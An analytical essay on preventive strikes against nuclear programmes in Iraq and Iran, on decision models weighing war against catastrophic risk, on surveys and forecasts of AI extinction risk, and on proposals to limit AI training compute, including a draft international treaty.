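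After the invasion of Iraq, American investigators concluded that the country's nuclear programme had ended in 1991. Nearly 4,500 American troops died in the war. Amy Hagopian and colleagues (2013) surveyed Iraqi households and estimated about 405,000 excess deaths by 2011, with a range from 48,000 to 751,000. Since Iraq had no nuclear programme, the war did not reduce any immediate nuclear danger. It did remove the chance that Saddam Hussein would restart the programme, but inspections and sanctions were already limiting that chance with far less harm.

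### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

A 2015 agreement barred Iran from enriching uranium above 3.67%. The United States withdrew from it in 2018, and by June 2025 Iran had accumulated 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That could have supplied up to ten bombs, according to Infobae's *La agencia atómica de la ONU instó a Irán a permitir el* (2026), though Iran denied wanting any.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, a day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Benjamin Netanyahu (2025), Israel's prime minister, described Iran's programme as a threat to "Israel's very survival". He said that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs, had begun turning it into weapons and could have a bomb within a year or even a few months. In March, however, the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that American agencies did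 not believe Iran was building a weapon. Much of this disagreement was about Iran's intentions, since a state can hold enough material for a bomb without deciding to make one.

The United States joined Israel's campaign and bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. The human rights group HRANA counted 1,190 people killed in Iran by Israeli and American strikes over twelve days of fighting. Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel. President Trump called the nuclear sites "obliterated". In *Historic Victory Achieved in 12 Days of Operation Rising Lion*, Netanyahu (2025) claimed on 24 June to have removed two threats of annihilation, from nuclear weapons and from 20,000 ballistic missiles.

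Before Israel attacked, IAEA inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost every day. Iran then barred them from the bombed sites. The inspectors have never seen a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they had planned to visit on the day of the attack (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026).

### The war that began in February 2026

In February 2026 American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva. Geo News' *Trump curiosity, Araqchi defiance shape Thursday's US-Iran nuclear talks narrative* reported that Iran was considering sending half of its highly enriched uranium abroad and diluting the rest. But on 26 February Iranian state television said that Iran rejected any transfer and would continue enriching. The same day Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, described "significant progress", according to KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up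 with no announcement of a deal* (2026). The two sides planned technical talks for the following week.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February instead. In the statement published by CTV News, Trump said the aim was "eliminating imminent threats from the Iranian regime", and he urged Iranians to take over their government. He also promised that Iran would "never have a nuclear weapon", as Shafaq News' *Trump after attack on Iran* (2026) reported. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, gave other reasons, including that Iran was building missiles and drones to shield its nuclear programme.

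Officials again gave no probability that Iran would build or use a bomb. A few days before the war, Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff had said that Iran was probably a week away from having bomb-making material. His claim is hard to reconcile with later evidence. The Straits Times' *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026) quotes Gabbard's written testimony that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability after June 2025, and adds that most experts thought an Iranian weapon was years away. If the experts were right, the war was a preventive attack, despite Trump's use of the word "imminent".

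The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iranian officials said that an American missile also killed at least 175 people at a school on the first day. Iran fired missiles and drones across the region and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil. By mid-June the conflict had killed more than 3,000 people in Iran, 26 in Israel, 13 American service members and about 3,700 people in Lebanon, according to The Straits Times' *The costs of the Iran war* (2026). Later counts are higher, with estimates for Iran alone ranging from about 3,400 to 7,650.

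Moody's Analytics estimated that the Iran war had cost American taxpayers and consumers at least $132 billion by June, including the effects of higher energy prices and interest rates. In November, Steven John (2026), in *The Iran war has cost U.S. households nearly $2,000 each*, reported a new Moody's figure that amounts to roughly $260 billion across all households. The Pentagon had spent $48.3 billion by 13 November, excluding damage to American bases, according to Business Standard's *Iran war costs surpass $48.3 billion; Pentagon yet to assess base damage*.

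In June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war, but fighting resumed on 8 July and the dispute over the strait continues. On 12 November Trump said that the United States did not need a deal with Iran. He had earlier defended the war as "the only answer" in the long term. He would wait until 2027 to decide on further military action, according to SGGP's *Mỹ tiêu tốn hơn 48 tỷ USD cho xung đột với Iran* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards refuse to discuss the nuclear programme until the dispute over the strait ends.

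### What the IAEA knows and does not know

On 27 October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that since June 2025 the agency had seen no work to repair or rebuild any of the bombed nuclear facilities. He also said the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material.

Besides the highly enriched uranium, inspectors cannot locate 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels, according to a restricted IAEA report of 13 November described in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They also cannot confirm how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, Iran still has. The agency has noticed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where it believes Iran stores much of the most enriched material. The vehicles might be moving uranium or might have some other purpose.

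Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but no other Iranian site. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

Grossi's two statements are consistent. Satellites can show whether anyone is rebuilding a large known plant, but they cannot show what is inside a tunnel or find a small workshop. Iran has already done most of the enrichment work, so a small hidden plant could finish it.

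### The arguments for and against attacking Iran

The case for the June 2025 strikes begins with Iran's uranium stockpile, which was too large for any plausible civilian use. Years of sanctions and talks had failed to stop its growth. The strikes wrecked large enrichment plants, and Iran made no visible attempt to restore them in the following 16 months. If Iran has held back because it fears another attack, the strikes delayed its nuclear programme even though they left the uranium intact. Rubio's point about missiles and drones adds a reason to act early, because an attack becomes riskier as the target improves its defences.

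Critics can reply that Iran kept the most important part of its programme, the enriched uranium, and that inspectors lost track of it. The attacks may also have given Iran a stronger motive to build a bomb. Khamenei had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, and his successors have seen an Iran without nuclear weapons attacked twice in nine months.

The evidence that Iran had not rebuilt its plants supports the first attack more than the second. If the plants were still not restored by February 2026, another war could do little to delay enrichment, and it interrupted talks about the remaining uranium. Iran's offer may have been insincere, but negotiators could have tested it in Vienna a week later. Defenders of the second war must therefore rely mainly on its other aims, such as destroying missiles, or on a secret nuclear danger for which they have published little evidence.

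A rough calculation shows how much the war's effect on expected deaths depends on how it changes Iran's choices. Suppose that Iran had a 50% chance of building a bomb and, if it built one, a 2% chance of using it, and that its use would kill a million people. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.02 × 1 million = 10,000 deaths. If the war halves the chance of a bomb, it avoids 5,000 expected deaths, fewer than the roughly 6,700 people it had killed by mid-June. If the chance of use is 10% instead, halving the chance of a bomb avoids 25,000. But if the war raises the chance of a bomb from 50% to 60%, it adds to expected deaths, however many people a bomb would kill.

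The word "never" leaves this question open. If it means that no sacrifice is too great, it would justify an attack after every sign of recovery, even without evidence that the attacks work. In practice, Trump has not behaved as if the stakes were unlimited. He has left 440 kg of uranium unaccounted for and postponed a decision on further strikes, apparently because another attack or an occupation would require too great a sacrifice.

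### When states attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps statistically analysed cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Including abandoned plans gave them more cases and let them study restraint as well as attack.

States were more likely to attack another state's nuclear programme, or to consider doing so, if the two had fought a violent conflict, if the other state's government was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies were very different. Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that governments accept serious consequences when they regard a particular country's acquiring nuclear weapons as a serious threat. The attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025 fit this pattern. The pattern does not show that the governments judged the threat correctly, since a history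 of conflict may lead them to exaggerate it.

In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann found that some attacks had delayed the target's nuclear programme, but warned against assuming that strikes elsewhere would be as effective. An attack can discourage foreign suppliers or destroy equipment that takes years to replace, but scientists keep their knowledge and the target can build its next plant underground.

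### How uncertainty leads to war

Formal models help to explain why states sometimes attack programmes that do not exist. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro ask why a state would arm if arming provokes a preventive attack. A credible threat to attack should deter the state if its rival can see everything it does, so there is neither a programme nor a war. But when the rival cannot see clearly, the state may arm in secret, and the rival may attack on suspicion alone. Debs and Monteiro apply this reasoning to the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

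In a simplified model of the rival's decision, let p be the probability that the target has a weapons programme, L the harm from letting it succeed, and C the harm from a war that would stop it. The rival should attack if pL is greater than C, or equivalently if p is greater than C/L.

| Harm from the bomb compared with the war | Lowest p that justifies an attack | Chance at that point that there is no programme |
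|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times | 10% | 90% |
| 100 times | 1% | 99% |
| Infinite | Any above zero | Up to almost 100% |

The third row adds the premise that the one percent doctrine leaves out, which is that the bomb would be far worse than the war. A government that follows the rule may expect to be wrong 99 times out of 100 and still think the attack worthwhile. Finite stakes can therefore lead to wars over programmes that probably do not exist, but only if that premise is true. An innocent target may also be unable to prove that it has no programme. Saddam Hussein had a reason to leave some doubt, because he wanted Iran to think he might still have chemical and biological weapons.

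Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) models a state that works towards a bomb over several years while its rival receives imperfect intelligence about its progress. The rival can tolerate a programme that seems far from success, but becomes more willing to strike a deal or go to war as its estimate of progress rises. Poor intelligence can lead it to attack a programme that is still far from a bomb, or to wait until it is too late to prevent one.

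A hypothetical example shows why inspections matter so much when a government is deciding whether to attack a rival's nuclear programme now or wait. Suppose that a war would do 10 units of harm and a rival's bomb would do 100. If the government waits a year, there is a 30% chance that a deal or a change of leadership will remove the danger. Otherwise it attacks, and the war does the same harm as it would have done a year earlier. Without inspectors, waiting is better only if the chance that the rival completes a bomb within the year is below 3.2%. If inspectors would detect nine out of ten attempts in time for the government to attack, the limit rises to 25%.

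By this reasoning, an attack that ends inspections makes another attack more likely, because the attacking government then has to treat a much weaker suspicion as grounds for war. Iran after June 2025 may be an example, although the American and Israeli governments had other motives in 2026.

### Few cases and missing alternatives

Before 2025 the main targets of attacks on nuclear facilities were wartime Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria, where Israel bombed a reactor in 2007. None of them has built a bomb, but this is limited evidence that the attacks worked, because most nuclear programmes end without a weapon anyway. Roughly 30 states have explored nuclear weapons and ten have built them. If attacks had no effect and each of the four targets had a two-in-three chance of failing, all four would fail about 20% of the time (2/3 to the fourth power).

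More cases would help only up to a point, because governments choose their targets. If they attack the most advanced programmes, attacks will look less effective than they are, because those programmes were the most likely to produce a weapon. If they attack only where they expect it to be easy, as Israel did at Osirak, attacks will look more effective than they would be against a dispersed and buried programme. Several attacks on one country are not independent tests either, because each changes what that country does next.

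Researchers also disagree about whether a raid succeeds if it delays a bomb by three years but convinces a wavering leader to build one. To settle this, a researcher has to estimate what the leader would have done without the raid, which nobody can observe. Captured records, such as those from Iraq, reduce this uncertainty but usually become available only after a government has fallen.

The cases in which governments held back are just as hard to interpret. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China's first test in 1964, but decided against it. China, the Soviet Union and North Korea all acquired the bomb, and none has used it in war in about 160 country-years of possession. If each year carried the same independent risk, this record would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a risk of nuclear use as high as about 1.9% a year for each country.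 At that rate, a single country would have about a 60% chance of using nuclear weapons within 50 years. The record is also compatible with a risk close to zero, so it cannot show whether nuclear use was avoided because the risk was low or because of luck.

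## Surveys and forecasts of the probabilities

The probability of nuclear war remains uncertain even after decades without one, and AI has no comparable record. A government calculating a break-even risk therefore has to rely largely on the judgments of informed people, which researchers collect through surveys and forecasting tournaments.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction before 2050, or a comparably permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%. Others thought the risk was low, and some thought too little is known to estimate it. In October the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers.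 Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher.

AI Impacts, a research group in California, runs much larger surveys. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues, and analysed 1,580 responses. It asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. A quarter of respondents said 1% or less and a quarter 25% or more, according to the figures in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

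The median had doubled since the 2023 survey, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, but the mean had risen only from 16.2%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The exact phrasing of the question seems to matter less. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions, and its *FAQ* reports that each version had a median of 5% or 10% in 2023.

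Only 10% of the people invited in 2024 responded. If the other 90% would have given an average of 5%, the mean for everyone invited would be about 6% instead of 18%. Self-selection can make a large difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reported that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave an average answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the event.

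The survey may also miss some of the most worried people, because leading AI companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts draws its sample. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%.

People who quote the survey often leave out the part of the question about disempowerment. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the median view as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". Disempowerment could leave billions of people alive, so a calculation that counts only deaths cannot use the whole 10%.

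Language models produce a similar figure. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models to the same question. The middle 90% lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers are hardly independent confirmation, since the models were probably trained on text that repeats the survey results.

### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute asks more specific questions. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions, about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts under two assumptions about progress by 2030. In the slow case, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid case it can match or surpass the best humans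 at both mental and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 10% in the last row matches the AI Impacts median only by coincidence. Unlike the AI Impacts question, the institute's question excludes disempowerment without mass death and includes disasters that nine in ten people would survive.

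Probability estimates are much higher when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 study in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business continued as usual. But the examples of such an outcome included a loss of more than $100 billion, and $100 billion is less than 1% of what Covid-19 cost the United States.

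The institute's best-known exercise is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Participants could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

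This gap may be partly due to who participated. About 42% of the experts, but 9% of the superforecasters, had attended meetups for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. A follow-up study also traced many of the disagreements to broader differences in worldview.

### How the forecasters have done

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have known answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

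The superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk may therefore be out of date. Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 10% chance of sufficiently powerful AI this century, and a 4% chance that such AI, if built, would kill everyone, for a total risk of 0.4%. If the forecaster raises the first figure to 50%, the total becomes 2%, even though they are no more worried about what powerful AI would do. The resolved questions test only the first figure, so they don't show whether 4% is a good estimate of the chance that such AI would kill everyone.

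Neither group was clearly more accurate across all the subjects in the tournament. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple prediction that nothing would change, although combining their forecasts improved accuracy. The institute found no significant link between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risks.

### The yearly risk of nuclear war

The same tournament produced forecasts of nuclear catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* lists them as 0.5% by 2030, 1.83% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. Spread evenly over the years from 2022, these forecasts imply an annual risk of 0.05–0.07%, or roughly 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,500. The forecast for extinction through nuclear war by 2100 was 0.074%.

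In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), the engineer Martin Hellman broke one route to war into steps. He counted three events in 50 years that might have started a crisis like the one over Cuba, and one that did, which gives a rate of 2% a year for such crises. He put the chance that such a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10–50%, and the chance that this would grow into full-scale war also at 10–50%. Multiplying these figures gives an annual probability of full-scale war by this route of between 0.02% (0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1) and 0.5% (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5).

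Hellman's method shows where people disagree, but its first step depends on a single crisis and the other two on judgment. It also leaves out other routes, such as a false alarm.

Surveys about a single nuclear explosion give higher figures. In 2005 the office of the American senator Richard Lugar asked security experts to estimate the chance of a nuclear attack, including one by terrorists, anywhere in the world within ten years. The median estimate was 20%. No attack occurred, which was the more likely outcome under that estimate.

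### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that none of the AI estimates should guide governments. An insurer can base a forecast on thousands of past accidents, but nothing resembling extinction by AI has happened. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed many small impacts and understand the physics. No comparable theory exists for AI, so forecasters have only their personal judgment.

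Narayanan and Kapoor show that a good record does not justify trusting a forecaster's probabilities for rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate one-in-a-million dangers 10,000-fold and still keep an excellent record.

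Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of AI risk are likely to be exaggerated, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens. They also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore oppose restrictions on AI development and favour policies that would help even if the risk is negligible.

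The argument about records is most convincing when the choice is between 1% and one in a million. By the same reasoning, exposing someone who never gives a probability below 10% would take roughly 10,000 forecasts, which is feasible. The lack of similar past events is harder to overcome, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI.

A government that rejects every estimate must still decide whether to restrict AI. If it doesn't, it acts as if the danger is too small to justify restrictions. One reader of the essay pointed out that uncertainty also undermines the essay's claim that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit freedom. That is a reasonable default when a government can correct its mistakes, but nobody could correct a failure to prevent extinction. Anyone who proposes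 an airstrike bears at least as heavy a burden of proof.

Another reader pointed out that the break-even formula requires the change in risk that a policy would cause, while most surveys collect estimates of the total risk. Respondents may already assume that governments will intervene, in which case a low estimate is no argument against intervening. The Forecasting Research Institute's two scenarios come closer to providing the change in risk, because the estimated risk by 2100 is eight percentage points lower if progress is slow. But progress might be slow because the technology is difficult, which would carry none of the dangers of a treaty that drives research into secret laboratories.

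### What the public would accept

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. This preference does not show what risk of extinction they would accept. Someone who would accept a 0.1% risk but thinks the risk is 1% has a reason to want a slowdown, and so does someone who would accept 5% but thinks it is 10%. To separate these cases, a pollster would have to ask people both how large they think the risk is and how much they would accept. Haggstrom's expectation that most people would refuse even a 1% risk in return for very long lives is plausible, but a preference for slower development cannot confirm it.

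The public may also see less danger than specialists. In the 2026 panel, members of the public gave a 35% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, while experts gave 62% and superforecasters 70%. Support for a slowdown could therefore rise or fall as people learn what specialists think, even if their risk tolerance stays the same.

### Break-even risk across the estimates

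Suppose a policy cuts the risk from AI by a fifth, as in the earlier example where the risk fell from 5% to 4%, but might start a war that kills 2 billion people. If p is the risk that AI kills all 8 billion people, the break-even risk of war is 0.2 × p × 8/2, or 0.8p. The table treats every estimate as a risk that AI kills everyone, which makes the break-even risks based on the AI Impacts surveys too high.

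| Estimate | Risk from AI | Break-even risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median, 2022 | 0.38% | 0.3% |
| Researchers' lower quartile, 2024 | 1% | 0.8% |
| AI experts' median, 2022 | 3% | 2.4% |
| Researchers' median, 2023 | 5% | 4% |
| Researchers' median, 2024 | 10% | 8% |
| Researchers' mean, 2024 | 18.3% | 14.6% |
| Researchers' upper quartile, 2024 | 25% | 20% |

A policy with a 0.1% risk of war passes in every row, and one with a 25% risk fails in every row. A policy with a 3% risk fails in the first three rows and passes in the other four. The verdict on this policy changes when the risk from AI is 3.75%, so a government only needs to know whether the AI risk is above or below that level. The surveys cannot settle this, because there are respectable estimates both above and below 3.75%.

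The assumption that the policy removes a fifth of the risk matters just as much, and none of these surveys provides evidence for it. If the policy removes only a twentieth, every limit in the table falls by three quarters, and even a 0.1% risk of war is too high on the superforecasters' estimate.

The choice between median and mean can also change the conclusion. A government that wants to minimise expected deaths should use the mean, even when the true risk is probably much lower. For example, if there is a 10% chance that the true risk is 30% and a 90% chance that it is 0.1%, the mean is about 3.1%. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, warns that means can mislead when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and they do give a poor picture of the most likely situation.

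The case for cheap precautions depends less on which estimates are used. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* uses the superforecasters' figures to estimate that cutting the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 by one-hundredth of its initial level would be worth about $8.4 billion to the United States, though its author had not checked the calculations. The experts' figures would make the cut worth almost seven times as much. A $5 billion programme that achieved it would be worthwhile on either set of figures. One of Hanania's readers argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. This is largely true of inexpensive safety measures, but not of risky enforcement, where the break-even risk of war would be 1.6% for the lower chance of extinction and 13.6% for the higher.

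Uncertainty about the risk of nuclear war can also change whether the policy is justified. Suppose that enforcing an AI treaty would double the yearly risk of nuclear war for ten years. If that risk is normally 0.05% a year, as the tournament forecasts suggest, enforcement adds about half a percentage point, and the policy breaks even when the risk from AI is about 0.6%. If it is normally 0.5%, the top of Hellman's range, enforcement adds nearly five points, and the risk from AI would have to be about 6% for the policy to break even.

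## Limits on computing power and the comparison with nuclear controls

Most proposals for an AI treaty would restrict the specialised chips on which companies train their systems. During training, computers adjust billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well. Researchers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. The largest training runs take more than 10^25 FLOP.

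### Why chips are a point of control

Data, algorithms and finished models are hard for a government to control because anyone who has them can copy them easily. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why computing power is easier to govern: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and inspectors can count the chips and the calculations they perform.

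Few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print their finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the supply of high-speed memory. China is developing its own supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips.

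AI chips also use a lot of electricity. The Nvidia H100, a common model, draws about as much power as an average home. A data centre with 50,000 of them therefore uses as much as a town, as Scher (2025) points out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

### Instruments in force and proposed

Governments already use the milder controls. The table lists the main controls from least to most severe, with their status as Ansari described it in April 2026.

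| Instrument | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting thresholds | Developers assess and report on very large models | In force in the European Union, revoked in the United States |
| Export controls | Sellers need permission to ship advanced chips to certain countries | In force in the United States |
| Chip registries and location checks | Authorities track each advanced chip | Proposed |
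| Licensing | Developers need permission before a large training run | Proposed |
| International cap or halt | States forbid training above a set size | Proposed |

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A US executive order of October 2023 also required reports on large training runs, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Both systems relied on developers' own figures.

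Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and ASML's most advanced machines are also restricted. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls backfire by pushing the rival to develop its own chips faster. A later treaty would be harder to verify, since more of the world's chips would come from factories outside the existing supply chain.

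A registry would record each advanced chip from the factory until its destruction, much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material. Location checks could supplement the registry. A trusted server would send the chip a coded question and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari reports an estimate that a simple version, with several dozen servers, would cost under $1 million over several years.

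Under a licensing system, developers would need permission before starting a large training run, which the AI Act does not require. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes supporting such rules with chips that need a valid licence to work normally. In one design, a chip would run at 1% of its usual performance once its licence expired. Ansari judges that hardware secure enough for this purpose still needs years of research.

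An international cap would forbid training above a set amount of computing power everywhere. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft that takes principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, distinguish a halt from an "off switch", the laws, institutions and technology that would let governments stop AI development if they chose to. Someone who thinks the present danger is small could support building the off switch in case the evidence changes. But even an unused off switch requires governments to track chips, so it brings some of the burdens of a halt.

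### The 2025 draft agreement

MIRI's draft, published in November 2025, aims to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of an executive council on which each member has a veto. A technical body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits.

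| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |

The ban would start below the amount of computing power used to train many existing models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using these models but not substantially retrain them. For runs in the monitored range, on-site American and Chinese inspectors would have to give written approval and check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for safety tests, medical technology and self-driving cars.

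States would have 120 days to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Companies would keep ownership of their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

The limit on clusters follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 calculations a second, so a run of 10^22 FLOP takes them

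10^22 / (1.6 × 10^16) = 625,000 seconds, or about a week.

A run of 10^24 operations takes 100 times as long, or two years, which makes a banned run impractical on unmonitored chips. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could in principle finish the same run in under three hours, so inspectors would have to monitor large facilities continuously.

Inspectors would use cameras and measurements of power and network traffic to tell whether a facility was training a new model or running an old one. They could also repeat some of the operator's declared calculations and compare the results. If they could not verify what a facility was doing, the operator would have to switch off its chips. Supervision of new chips would begin at the factory, and the council could limit annual production so that no state could build up a large reserve and then leave the treaty.

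MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the draft treaty also restricts research because better algorithms and chips reduce the scale of training that a dangerous model needs, so a limit on training alone would gradually lose its effect. The treaty would ban or supervise work on more efficient AI chips and on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. As a precedent, MIRI cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it.

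In a 2026 conference paper that defends the draft and shares its title, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Authorities could interview these people and protect whistleblowers. But Scher has described verifying a research ban as one of the plan's weak points.

A state could leave the treaty on 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT. During the notice period, the other members could act to ensure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. Penalties for violations would begin with extra monitoring and sanctions, and the draft allows military force as a last resort.

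The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues would lift it once researchers had a multi-year record of solving the problems of making AI pursue human goals and governments had strong controls on misuse. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. MIRI therefore suggests starting with smaller steps, such as having the United States and China notify each other of major training runs.

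### What a halt would cost

Scher and colleagues list the main disadvantages of their plan. It would give up useful AI capabilities, end the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, put sensitive information at risk during inspections, and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They do not estimate the size of any of these disadvantages.

Bostrom's model roughly measures the medical harm of delay by counting the deaths that superintelligence might prevent. Jones's models show how much growth could be worth, but they assume AI's effect on growth rates, so they cannot show how much income a particular limit would sacrifice. A ban on AI models larger than those in use today would presumably sacrifice much less if existing models already provide most of the benefits.

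Surveillance is a harm even if nobody abuses it. A developer in the monitored range would have to show inspectors all its training code and data, which might include medical or banking records. The draft would require inspectors' access to be logged and forbid them to take copies away. Ansari argues that better engineering cannot fully remove the conflict between verification and privacy, because stronger verification requires more information about what people do with their computers.

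Critics also fear that control over chips would concentrate power. An oppressive government could use a chip registry against its opponents, and established companies could use licensing to keep out competitors. Countries with few chips of their own would have little influence over the rules. Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development is more dangerous because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence.

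Scher's earlier work with Barnett does not fully support this reply. They rated the risk of lasting authoritarian rule or some other harmful permanent order as medium under a halt, medium if governments regulate AI lightly, and high only under an American national project to build superintelligence first. These ratings are judgments, but they suggest that how much a halt would reduce this risk depends on what would happen without it.

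A halt might also lead to secret development. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders could have to choose between letting a secret project succeed and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. They give no probability for this, although it could cancel much of the treaty's benefit. But they argue that waiting carries a similar risk, because governments may build large secret facilities anyway once they recognise the military value of AI.

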